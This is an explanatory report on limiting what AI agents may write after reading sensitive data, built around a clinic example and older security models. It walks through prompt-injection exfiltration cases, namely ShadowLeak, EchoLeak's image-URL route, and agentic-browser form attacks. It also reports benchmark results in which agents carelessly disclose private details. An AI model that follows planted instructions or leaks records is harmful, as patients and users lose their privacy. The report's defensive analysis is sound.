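# Restricting what AI agents may write after they have read sensitive data, and judging when exposure is irreversible

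## How an agent comes to hold sensitive data

An AI agent is a language model and the software that runs it in a loop and executes its tool calls. A tool is any operation the software offers the model, such as querying a database, searching the web or sending an email. Agents increasingly work on private data. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, mentions clinical agents that read patient records, analytics agents that read payroll tables and personal assistants that read their users' correspondence.

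An agent that has read a sensitive record can pass it on through any later write, meaning any action with an effect that another party can observe, including a web request or a deletion. One defence is to limit these writes. How strict the limit should be depends partly on whether anyone can still remove the data from the places it has reached. A more cautious course is to keep agents away from sensitive data altogether. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Much of the work that Lahjouji and Colaco describe already goes beyond such tasks.

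In this example, a clinic has five staff members. A manages the practice, B and C treat patients, D handles purchasing and E works at reception. The clinic's agent can read three items, each with its own set of permitted readers (the people or systems that may read it).

| Item | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Patient record | {A, B, C} |
| Staff schedule | {A, B, C, D, E} |
| Supplier contract | {A, D} |

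The agent can also send email, search the web, edit shared pages and save notes to memory.

### The agent loop

Suppose A asks the agent to find a new appointment for a patient and to let E know. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, sets out the cycle that follows:

1. The software sends the model a request that contains its instructions, A's message and a description of each tool.
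2. The model replies with a structured request for a tool call, which names the tool and gives its arguments. Here it asks for the patient's record.
3. The software runs the query against the clinic's database. The model itself runs nothing.
4. The software sends a new request, which contains the original messages, the model's reply and the record that came back.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2, perhaps with the schedule next and the email to E after that, until the model replies without asking for a tool.

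The text that the model receives at each step is its context window, and a session is one run of the agent that starts from a fresh context window. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software joins the whole conversation into a single string and feeds it to the model again at every iteration. Unless the software cuts it out, the model therefore receives the record with every later request in the session, whether the task is drafting the email to E or picking search terms for an unrelated question an hour later.

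Because the model in this loop only requests tool calls, the clinic's software can decline to run them. The exceptions are tools such as web search, which Anthropic runs on its own servers. One request from the clinic's software can set off several searches before any response reaches the clinic, so a check inside that software would come too late to stop them.

### Two permitted calls and one leak

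An ordinary permission check applies to one call at a time. Suppose the agent, acting for A, reads a patient's record and then emails E that the patient needs a longer slot because of chemotherapy. Both calls pass their checks, because A may read the record and the clinic gave the agent an email tool for such errands. But E has now learned something from a record that E may not read. If the agent had written to E before opening the record, the email could not have contained the diagnosis. A check on a single call misses this problem because it covers neither the order of the calls nor the information that moved between them.

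Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for developers, gives a similar example from an office. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the numbers but not yet authorized to see them. The agent is allowed to read and answer both emails, and if it works unsupervised it may well send Marco the figures. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, describe the gap more generally, writing that tool permissions determine whether an agent may call a tool, but not which values from the context may go into the arguments, for what purpose or to which destination.

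Checking permissions more often does not close this gap, because both permissions in the clinic are current and correct when the agent uses them. Checking at every call does deal with a problem the Australian Signals Directorate warns about, in which a system evaluates permissions only once, at start-up, and an attacker can then exploit an approval that has gone stale.

A careful model might leave the diagnosis out of the email, but models differ widely in how careful they are. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) ran fifteen agents through 117 everyday scenarios, such as sending a colleague a list of office supplies from a shopping list that also held personal items. Each scenario specified what the message had to include and what it had to leave out, and none involved an attacker. Twelve of the fifteen agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 had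 the lowest rate, 13.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which completed the most tasks, leaked in 98.3%. These figures do not estimate how often a clinic's agent would leak, because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios in which other models disclosed too much. The differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves. Three lightweight mitigations cut leakage among attempted tasks by 33 to 36 percentage points. Still, even a 13.7% leak rate on a deliberately hard test is a weak basis for trusting the model alone with patient records.

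On *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, violation rates ranged from 15.80% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.87% for Grok-3. Both models are now old, but the pattern of who received the leaks may hold for longer than the rates. Agents leaked more in messages to superiors than in messages to subordinates, and generally more to colleagues than to outsiders. If that pattern also holds in the clinic, the stray diagnosis is more likely to reach E than to reach a stranger.

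### Exposure and disclosure

Exposure happens when sensitive data enters anything that can shape the agent's later output. Disclosure happens when that data, or information derived from it, reaches someone who is not allowed to have it. In the clinic example, exposure happens at step 4, when the record enters the context window, and disclosure happens when E receives the email. If the agent had only answered A and the session had ended there, there would have been exposure but no disclosure.

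American health-privacy law defines disclosure more narrowly than this report does. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines it as the release of information, in any manner, outside the entity that holds it. The email to E stays inside the clinic, so it would not be a disclosure in that sense, though it might break other rules. It counts as a disclosure in this report because E is not a permitted reader.

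Agents often read more sensitive data than the task requires. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an incident that NordLayer says it found at a company. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine some proposed software changes, and the assistant needed one access token to do so. It read the entire configuration file that held the token, which also contained production passwords and credentials for a human resources system. It did this in ten sessions over three weeks. When a fresh copy of the project lacked that file, the assistant fetched all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. NordLayer sells security products, but the mechanism it describes is fairly ordinary. The tool returned the whole file, and the loop put all of it into the context window.

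Each of those reads also sent the passwords to the outside company that hosted the model. That was already a disclosure unless the engineer's employer counted the host as a permitted reader. Costa and colleagues assume that adversaries do not directly observe the model's inputs or outputs, so they do not treat the host as a possible adversary. The three sets in the clinic rest on the same assumption. If an organisation cannot make that assumption, the first read discloses the data, and restricting later writes cannot undo that.

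From the context window the data can spread, and it can come to rest in several places:

- The context window holds the data for the rest of the session, since the software resends it with each request.
- A memory store carries notes from one session to later ones, where, as Lahjouji and Colaco point out, they can surface in front of a different user.
- Files that the agent creates or edits, including the clinic's shared pages, keep whatever it copied into them after the session ends.
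- Logs may keep everything, since the guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* sends every prompt, tool call and response to storage that nobody can alter.
- The weights of a model, the numbers that training adjusts, can absorb the data if someone later trains on a transcript of the session.

The effort of getting data out again differs enormously between these places.

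### Labels

To restrict what an agent writes, the software needs a way to identify what kind of data has entered the session. A label is a machine-readable mark that records who may read a piece of data or how sensitive it is. Information-flow control, the field that studies labels, is decades older than language models. Lahjouji and Colaco write that it follows data as it moves and combines, whereas access control makes one decision at the source.

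Labels for confidentiality can be as coarse as "public" and "secret". A finer version uses the set of permitted readers itself. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual way to combine such labels. Write R(x) for the permitted readers of x. If a text z derives from x and y, then

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y),

so only people who may read both sources may read the result. A note that draws on the staff schedule and the supplier contract has the readers {A, D}. A note that draws on the patient record and the contract has only {A}.

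Integrity labels instead record how far the source of the data can be trusted. In the simple version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. Costa and colleagues also describe a version in which the label is the set of everyone who could have written the data. When z is derived from x and y, its label is the union of theirs, W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y). So as an agent reads more, fewer people are allowed to see what it produces, and more people could have influenced it. The two kinds of label vary independently. For example, a patient record that only staff can edit is secret and trusted, while a page on the open web is public and untrusted.

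Both rules are cautious by design. A model's output might not depend on the contract in its context window, but the software cannot reliably detect this, so in the basic scheme the output takes on the labels of everything the model received. The original labels also have to be correct. For code, Microsoft and GitHub label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private repositories as private and trusted. The clinic's record system presumably tracks who may open each record. Plain files are harder to label because, as Lahjouji and Colaco observe, they usually carry no access rules of their own, so someone has to decide what label a spreadsheet should get.

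### Prompt injection

Integrity matters because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads to redirect what it does. The attack works because the clinic's instructions, A's request and the text of a web page all reach the model in one context window, and models do not reliably distinguish authorized instructions from text that merely looks like them. If the clinic's agent looks up a supplier's address, the page it finds might contain an instruction to email the patient's details somewhere. Security writers often call this indirect prompt injection, and use "direct" when the attacker types into the agent's input.

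Microsoft's article describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants. A malicious user opened an issue (a public request for a change) in a public code repository, asking for information from a private repository to be posted as a comment. An agent handling the issue for someone with access to both repositories could make that information public.

A planted text can also make a less conspicuous request. Dong and colleagues gave models a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked them to prepare a product offer, a harmless task. A memo that an attacker could have written claimed that the offer required those attributes. The five models were each called 24 times, and they put protected values into the tool arguments in 20.8% to 75.0% of calls, depending on the model. The overall rate fell from 66.7% under the weakest privacy instructions to 26.7%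 under the strictest. Under the strictest, the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing, while the three Claude models together leaked in 8 of 18 calls. The samples are small, the customers were invented, and the software captured the arguments without sending them anywhere. Still, the same written policy prevented leaks in only some of the models, which makes it an unreliable safeguard.

Most of the danger comes from agents that combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, according to guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, as summarised by Help Net Security. The clinic's agent has all three. Removing web search would eliminate one source of planted instructions, though incoming mail, if the agent read any, would be another. It would not prevent the email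 to E, which needed no attacker and drew only on trusted data. Confidentiality labels apply with or without an attacker. As Costa and colleagues note, checking them before data goes out limits an injection's effect but does not prevent it. The model may still follow the planted instruction and request the email, but the software can refuse to send it.

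## The rule that limits writing after reading

The clinic's software can refuse to send an email that the model requests, but it needs a rule for when to refuse. Designers of military computers worked on the same problem in the late 1960s, when people with different security clearances began to share one machine. A program on such a machine, like the clinic's agent, could read a sensitive file and then write the information where the wrong people would see it.

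### The high-water mark

ADEPT-50 was a time-sharing system, one that let several people use a computer at once, and the System Development Corporation built it for classified government and military work. In 1969 Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, described how it labelled new files. Every file had an authority, which was one of four levels from unclassified to top secret, and a set of categories, which restricted it to people working in particular areas. While a user's job ran, the system kept two running values. After the job had opened its e-th file, these were

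A(e) = max(A(e−1), authority of the file)

C(e) = C(e−1) ∪ categories of the file

A job began at the lowest authority with no categories. If it opened a secret file and then an unclassified one, its authority rose to secret and stayed there. When the job created a file, the system gave the file the job's current authority and categories. It updated them when the job closed the file, in case the job had opened something more sensitive in the meantime. Weissman called the job's running authority and categories the "high-water mark", after the ring that bath water leaves on a tub.

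The method was a compromise between operations staff, who feared that automatic labelling would overclassify too many files, and security officers, who feared it would underclassify too many. Weissman reported that his scheme rarely underclassified files but tended to overclassify those that a job created late in its run. A job that opened one secret file in the morning would still mark its output secret in the afternoon, whatever the output contained.

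The high-water mark also had a serious gap, because it labelled only new files. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, pointed out that a program could read classified data and copy it into an existing unclassified file. In the clinic, a high-water mark would correctly label a new page that the agent creates, but it would not stop the agent from adding a diagnosis to a page that E already reads.

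### The ban on writing down

The Bell–LaPadula model, from the early 1970s, closes that gap. Landwehr reduces it to two axioms. No user may read information classified above their clearance ("no read up"), and no user may lower the classification of information ("no write down"). The ban on writing down rests on a condition called the *-property, or star property.

Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out the argument for it in five steps:

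1. A program that can read a more sensitive file and write to a less sensitive one might copy information from the first into the second.
2. If it did, the contents of the less sensitive file would no longer match the level on record for it.
3. The system would then have lost the ability to control the situation accurately.
4. Losing control in this way is undesirable.
5. The system must therefore not allow a program to have both kinds of access at once.

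The first step requires only that the program could have copied something. It doesn't require proof of copying, which nobody could reliably provide for a language model.

Bell also simplified the check by giving each program a current security level. When a program wanted to open a file, the system compared that level with the file's, instead of searching through everything the program had open. The program could read files at or below its current level and add to files at or above it. To both read and change a file, it needed a current level equal to the file's.

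Bell's check covered the files that a program had open at the same moment. A program could close a secret file and ask for a lower current level, and the system would compare the new level only with the files still open. This is safe if the program keeps nothing from the closed file, but an agent keeps the file's contents in its context window. An agent therefore needs Bell's limit on writing combined with Weissman's running history of what the job has read.

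### Why the ban applies to programs

When documents were on paper, military security relied mostly on the person handling them, so it may seem strange to stop a program from writing something when its user has clearance and good sense. Landwehr explains that a clearance followed an investigation, that the law punished improper handling of classified information, and that a pen or a typewriter could not leak a document without its user's cooperation.

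A program can leak data without its user's knowledge. The user usually did not write the program, and whoever did may have made it secretly copy whatever it displays to a file they can read. Landwehr defines a Trojan horse as a program that masquerades as a useful service while leaking data. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* gives the military case, in which someone with only a Secret clearance uses a Trojan horse to trick a Top Secret user into releasing Top Secret information. A check on the Top Secret user finds nothing wrong, because that user may read the data and the program runs with that user's permissions. The restriction therefore has to apply to the running program, however trustworthy its user is.

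An agent can also receive hidden instructions through prompt injection, in a web page or an email it reads while working, so inspecting its software beforehand would not reveal them.

Bell exempted trusted programs from the *-property, but a program counted as trusted only if someone had demonstrated that it would never mix information in the forbidden way. An engineer might demonstrate this for a short conventional program by examining its code. Language models fall far short of that standard, because their behaviour depends on whatever text they receive, and even the most careful agent in Goel and Gurevych's tests sometimes leaked. B, who treats patients, reads records and then talks to E at reception all day, and the clinic relies on B's discretion. The clinic doesn't have enough evidence to give the agent the same exemption, even when it is working for A.

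Bell wrote that the revised model protected against mistakes as well as hidden instructions, because it kept untrusted programs from degrading the system through a bug or an unexpected side effect. An AI agent makes this kind of mistake when it mentions chemotherapy in an email to be helpful.

### The Chinese Wall

The military rules are based on fixed clearances. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a commercial rule based on what a person has already read. Under this rule, an analyst in a financial firm may not advise a company while holding inside knowledge of a competitor. In the United Kingdom, the Stock Exchange's version of the rule had the force of law.

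Brewer and Nash group all the files about one company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. The computer records which files each analyst has opened. A new analyst may open any file. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst may still open Bank A's but not Oil Company B's. If the analyst had opened Oil Company B's files first, Oil Company A's would be unavailable instead.

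This rule about reading doesn't stop information from reaching someone indirectly. Suppose User A can read the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, while User B can read those of Oil Company B and Bank A. If User A copies something about Oil Company A into Bank A's files, User B can read it there. User B, an analyst for Oil Company B, can then learn about its competitor even though neither user has opened a forbidden file.

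Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that an analyst may write to one company's dataset only if the analyst has no access to unsanitised information in any other company's dataset. Information is unsanitised if nobody has disguised it to hide which company it concerns. They prove that, under this rule, unsanitised information never leaves its own company's dataset, while sanitised information can move freely.

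Under this rule, reading can take away a permission to write. An analyst who has opened only Bank A's files may write to them. If the analyst then opens Oil Company A's files, which the reading rule allows, the analyst can no longer write to Bank A's. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues, 2024) draws attention to this loss of write access. Similarly, when the clinic's agent opens the supplier contract halfway through a task, it can no longer update a page it could edit before.

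Brewer and Nash insisted that the record of past reading belongs to the human user rather than to each program the user runs. Otherwise an analyst could open one oil company's files in one program and its competitor's in another, carrying what they learned from the first to the second. If an agent starts a session with a fresh context window, and no memory store or file brings the old data back, it carries nothing over from earlier sessions, so the record can belong to the session.

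### The permitted-readers rule

At the clinic, D may read the supplier contract but not the patient record, while B may read the record but not the contract. Sets of permitted readers can express this, but levels such as secret and top secret can't, because they put people in an order and neither D nor B may read everything the other can.

They also follow from the military categories. Landwehr explains that someone needs a clearance for every compartment whose information they want to read. Weissman's set of categories grows by union as a job opens files, so the group of people cleared for all of them shrinks by intersection.

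Write R(x) for the permitted readers of an item x, as before. After an agent has read the items x₁ to xₙ, the permitted readers for the session are

P = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ)

The rule allows a write only if its audience, meaning everyone who could observe it, is a subset of P. Before the agent has read anything with a label, P contains everyone. Each read can shrink P but never enlarge it.

Suppose the clinic has a shared page that A and B can see and a message channel that A, B, C and D can see. The agent reads the staff schedule, the patient record and the supplier contract in turn.

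| Read so far | Permitted readers | Page seen by {A, B} | Channel seen by {A, B, C, D} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff schedule | {A, B, C, D, E} | Allowed | Allowed |
| Schedule and patient record | {A, B, C} | Allowed | Blocked |
| Schedule, record and supplier contract | {A} | Blocked | Blocked |

After the agent reads the patient record and the schedule, it can still write to the page, because A and B may both read everything it has read. The software blocks the channel only because one of its readers, D, may not read the patient record. Once the agent has also read the contract, only A may read everything it has read. The software then blocks the page too, because B may not read the contract, even if the agent is only correcting a spelling mistake. D may read the contract, but the agent cannot send D a message about it because the agent has also read the patient record.

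The agent can always reply to A. As long as an agent reads only what the person it works for may read, that person stays in P. An agent with wider access of its own could end up with an empty P, and it would then not be allowed to write to anyone.

The order of reading affects which writes the software allows, although the final set is the same. If the agent reads the schedule, posts the free appointments to the channel and then opens the record, the software allows every step. If it opens the record first, the software blocks the identical post.

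The rule also blocks the email to E from the original errand, since E is not in {A, B, C}. This stops the message about chemotherapy, but it also stops a message containing only the new appointment time, which E needs and A asked the agent to send. The rule would block a web search too, because the search company would see the search terms.

These results are crude because the software compares two sets of people and never examines the text. This also makes the rule hard to evade. A model could translate the diagnosis, abbreviate it or hide it in a list of numbers, and the software would still block the email. But the rule is weaker than non-interference, under which sensitive data must not affect anything an unauthorised person can observe.

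### Whether exposure alone should trigger the rule

The permitted-readers rule applies as soon as the agent has read something sensitive. Two widely used pieces of advice about agents apply the restriction only if the agent also handles untrusted content.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination described earlier of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", advises people who connect tools from different sources to avoid the combination entirely. He does not trust products that claim to detect prompt injection attacks. They may advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. He still defined the trifecta by the same three elements on his site in 2026.

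His list of affected products includes Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude app for the iPhone. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these problems, usually by closing the route through which stolen data could leave. These fixes restricted particular writes but did not make the models better at ignoring planted instructions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a limit for developers. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session:

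- Property A is "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs". The clinic's agent has it if it can open pages on the web.
- Property B is "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data", which the patient record is enough to satisfy.
- Property C is "An agent can change state or communicate externally". Editing a shared page or sending an email would count.

Some tasks need all three properties within a single context window. Meta says the agent should not perform these tasks autonomously and "at a minimum requires supervision", through either a person's approval or another reliable means of validation.

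Meta also lets an agent change its configuration during a session. For example, an agent may browse the web and then open internal systems, provided that a one-way switch disables its communication when it opens them. In this case, gaining access to private data does trigger a write restriction, but only because the agent browsed the web first.

For many agents, the narrow and broad conditions have much the same effect. An assistant that reads incoming mail is handling untrusted content almost all the time, whether or not anyone is attacking it, so the Rule of Two would already require a restriction or a supervisor. The two conditions differ in effect when an agent works only with trusted material. If the clinic removes web search and the agent reads no outside mail, the agent has properties B and C but not A. The Rule of Two then allows it to run unattended, even though it can open the patient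 record and tell E about the chemotherapy.

One of Meta's own examples is a coding agent that can access and change production systems. Its developers want it to work at scale with as little human intervention as possible. The safeguard is a filter that keeps out material by untrusted authors, but this doesn't stop the agent from reading a password in one system and writing it into a document that the whole company can open.

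The two approaches also differ in how they treat recipients. Meta suggests that an agent with properties A and B could still send email to trusted recipients. E is a trusted recipient in the ordinary sense, because the clinic employs E and has no reason to suspect an attack from reception. But E is not allowed to read patient records. The permitted-readers rule requires a list of who may read each item. This list takes more work to maintain than a list of trusted addresses, but it distinguishes B from E.

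Willison and Meta are writing about attacks, and neither claims that attacks are the only way for data to escape. Meta lists "agent mistakes" and "excessive privileges" among the problems that the Rule of Two does not cover, and it recommends the rule as a supplement to giving agents as little access as possible. Adopting the Rule of Two as a complete policy on disclosure would be a mistake.

### Leaks without an attacker

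How much this matters depends on how often agents overshare when nobody is trying to make them. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) tested this with agents that navigate the web. The benchmark simulates realistic tasks from beginning to end and gives the agent potentially sensitive information. The agent passes if it uses that information only where the task requires it, a principle known as data minimisation. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama-3 and Claude were all prone to using sensitive information they did not need, though a defence based on prompting reduced the leakage. Running whole tasks also gave a more realistic measure than asking the models questions about privacy, which is a reason for caution about a model that has only been shown to answer such questions well.

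Those models are old, but the 2026 tests by Goel and Gurevych, which also involved no attacker, show that the problem persists in newer ones. On *CI-Work*, colleagues generally received more leaks than outsiders, so a restriction that covers only external communication would miss the most likely recipients. None of these tests measures how many disclosures the broader rule would prevent in an ordinary clinic, but they show that the absence of an attacker is a poor reason to leave an agent's writes unrestricted.

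A defender of the narrower condition could reasonably reply that accidents and attacks may need different defences. Catching 95% of attacks is not enough, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until one version works. But nobody is searching for the accidents that a filter misses, so better prompts might be an adequate defence against oversharing, with hard restrictions reserved for sessions that include untrusted content. The lightweight mitigations that Goel and Gurevych tried cut leakage considerably.

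Whether that is adequate depends on the number of messages and on how much harm a single leak does. If an agent sends 200 messages a day after reading patient records and discloses something in 1% of them, two patients a day have their information exposed to someone who should not see it. This would hardly matter for lunch preferences, but it would be intolerable for diagnoses, and the clinic cannot make E forget what the email said.

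### The cost of the stricter rule

The main objection to restricting writes based on exposure alone is that it blocks much harmless work. Goel and Gurevych's scenarios support this objection as well as the rule. In the shopping-list scenario, if only the owner may read the list, the permitted-readers rule prevents the leak by blocking the entire message, so the colleague never learns which office supplies to buy. The same would happen in any scenario where the information the message needed came from the same item as the private details.

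The older systems had the same difficulty. Weissman's jobs overclassified their later files. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, called the write permission in the original Brewer–Nash model "very restricted", because a subject could get write access to only one object, and only early on. Kessler changed the write rule and prevented the indirect flow by adding more walls, which restrict what a subject may read. The clinic could make a similar trade by having the software refuse to open the supplier contract while the agent still has a page to update for B.

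Too much blocking can also weaken security. Landwehr warned that routine overclassification would probably lead to routine downgrading, making errors and deliberate violations harder to notice. If A has to approve every email sent after a patient record has been read, A will probably start approving them without reading them. Meta acknowledges that users of its own scheme may also confirm warnings blindly. A might catch more problems under a narrower rule that requires approval twice a week than under a strict one that requires it forty times a day.

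Some of the lost work is easy to recover. The agent can post the free appointments before it opens the record. It can also finish with the supplier contract, then start a new session for the shared page. That session reads only the record and the schedule, so its permitted readers are {A, B, C} again and the software allows the agent to write the page. ADEPT-50 began each job with a new high-water mark, and Meta's provision for a fresh context window serves the same purpose.

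Neither method helps with the email to E. The agent has to read the record to find out what kind of appointment the patient needs, and E has to be told the time afterwards. Someone with the authority to do so must approve sharing only the appointment time.

Exposure alone is the better trigger for records this sensitive, because the narrower condition leaves a known kind of leak unrestricted. Untrusted content still matters when the clinic decides how easily to grant an exception. If the session has contained only trusted material, A made the request to write to E, and the remaining danger is a stray detail that A could spot in the draft. If the agent has opened a web page, an attacker might have supplied both the recipient and the reason for writing, so A needs to check those as well as the text.

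## Which actions to block

The permitted-readers rule compares the people who may read everything a session has read with the people who would see the write. The clinic can work out who has permission from its labels, but who would see the write depends on what each tool does, which is hard to tell from the tool's name. A web search, for example, is a write as well as a read, because it sends the agent's query to a company outside the clinic. If the query combines a rare diagnosis with the name of a small town, the company may be able to tell which patient it concerns.

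For each tool, the clinic therefore needs to find out who can observe the call, its arguments and its effects. These may be different people. When the agent opens a page on a supplier's website, the supplier can see that the clinic sent a request and the exact address it requested. When the agent deletes a shared page, nobody else sees the arguments, but everyone who used the page can see that it has gone.

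In what follows, the agent is working for A and has read the staff schedule and the patient record, so the permitted readers are {A, B, C}. If a write's audience includes anyone else, the software can request approval from someone authorized to release the information, who first checks the exact text and recipients. The software should block the write outright if nobody can list the audience, or if the data would leave before anyone could check it.

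### Messages

Email is the easiest case, because the recipients are in the arguments. The software can allow a message to B and ask A about a message to E. It has to include anyone copied in, and look up the members of a group address each time the agent uses it, since a trainee who isn't allowed to read patient records could have joined the group yesterday. Calendar invitations need the same check, because everyone invited can read the title. The software should also ask A about a message to an outside address rather than block it, since A may have good reason to write to a hospital.

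Each approval should cover only one message. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, a guide to coding agents by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, calls for a fresh approval every time an agent attempts something that would break its isolation, and rejects letting one approval cover many later calls. If A's approval of a message telling E the appointment time also covered later messages, the next one could mention chemotherapy without A having approved it.

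### Searches and page requests

A request for a web page can carry data in its address, because the text after the site's name can be almost anything and whoever runs the site can read it in the server's records. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack called ShadowLeak that worked this way. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web to answer long questions, with access to a user's Gmail account. An email contained visually hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and then visit an address that included it. The request came from the service that ran the agent, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it. The attack was a demonstration, reported in June 2025 and fixed within about two months.

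The clinic can't count on network controls to stop such requests. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* reports that web search and web fetch bypass those controls entirely in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. If the searches run on Anthropic's servers, the clinic's software can't ask A about each query either. The software should therefore block searches by default after exposure. It can do this by leaving search off the list of tools it gives the model once the agent has opened the record. The agent can do any searches the task needs before opening it.

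Some browsing can continue if the agent reads stored copies of pages. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that limits browsing to cached content, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An attacker who runs a website sees nothing when ChatGPT reads the stored copy. OpenAI still sees the request, so the clinic has to count OpenAI as a permitted reader.

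Lockdown Mode also turns off Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads, and prevents code written in ChatGPT's Canvas editor from using the network. These restrictions are meant to stop planted instructions from sending data out. The instructions can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file and corrupt its answer, and OpenAI's help article *Lockdown Mode* cautions that data could still get out through connected apps or newly discovered techniques.

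The setting has two limitations for a clinic. It doesn't respond to what ChatGPT has read, so someone has to turn it on in advance, and users outside managed workspaces can turn it off for a single chat. It also doesn't block several kinds of write. ChatGPT can still save memories, users can still share conversations, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, keeps its network access.

Google Chrome uses a different check. It restricts web addresses written by the model to known, public ones, because they could otherwise carry private information (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). If an address was public before the session began, the model can't have composed it to contain a diagnosis.

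### Websites the agent operates

Some agents control a browser and can click, type and submit forms. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops content from one origin (roughly, one website) from reading content from another. But an agent that can see both sites can carry information between them.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. In their attack, a malicious page contains a planted instruction and a frame showing part of another site, such as a bank. When the user asks for a summary of the page, the agent includes the frame's contents and types the summary into a form on the attacker's page. The form then submits automatically.

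The researchers carried out the whole theft on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, using test pages. For Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, they showed only that the attack would be possible if a planted instruction succeeded. The attack also depends on whether the sensitive site lets other sites embed it in a frame, and on its cookie settings. Still, in these browsers the barrier between sites is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. Brave, Edge and Firefox restricted their agents more and had stronger security properties as a result.

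Chrome's answer to this problem is a feature that Parker calls Agent Origin Sets. For each task, a gating function decides which sites are relevant and sorts them into two groups:

- Read-only origins are sites whose content the model may receive.
- Read-writable origins are sites on which the agent may also click and type.

Chrome withholds frames from every other site, so in the attack above the model would not receive the bank's content unless the task involved the bank. The gating function never receives untrusted web content, which makes it hard for instructions on a page to get its site added to the list. The first version tracked only the read-writable sites. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the same restriction to relevant sites, and human approval before the agent finalises a contract, makes a payment or sends a mass email.

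A site can be relevant to a task without being permitted to read the data the agent has seen. Suppose A asks the agent to check a patient's record in one tab and order dressings from a supplier in another. Both sites are relevant, so the origin sets would let the agent type the diagnosis into the order form. After exposure, the clinic's software should ask A before the agent starts filling in a form on an outside site, because a page can send each keystroke to its server before anyone submits the form.

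### The reply to the user

A reply to A looks like the safest write of all, since A may read everything in the session. It can still reach other people if the program that displays it contacts other servers. Researchers at Aim Security found this weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. They called their attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of security flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot could not send email on its own, so a list of its tools would have shown no obvious way to reach an outsider. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out how the data escaped:

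1. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions that seemed to address the human reader, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions did not catch them.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put an image in its answer. The image's address contained sensitive details from the context window.
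4. Microsoft's software normally removed outside links from answers, but it missed a variant notation that gives the address separately from the link.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. It could load images only from approved domains, so the address pointed to a Microsoft Teams service on an approved domain.
6. The Teams service fetched the attacker's address, and the attacker could read the data in the server's records.

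The employee did not have to click anything. Ravia (2025) reports in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the researchers knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, before any known use against a customer.

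Similar routes have turned up since. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot that needed one click on a link. Microsoft's software made dangerous parts of an answer harmless only after Copilot had finished writing it. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested an image in it by then. The request went to Bing, an approved domain, and Bing fetched the attacker's address.

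*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks on Copilot in December that needed no click. One again used an image address that Bing fetched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft patched it on 15 November, five months after Varonis had published the earlier attack through Bing. The researchers knew of no affected customers.

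The clinic can allow plain-text replies to A. After exposure, its software should remove images and links from the model's answer before they reach the screen, including while the answer is still arriving. If A clicks a link, it can carry the same data as an image that loads automatically.

### What makes an approved domain safe

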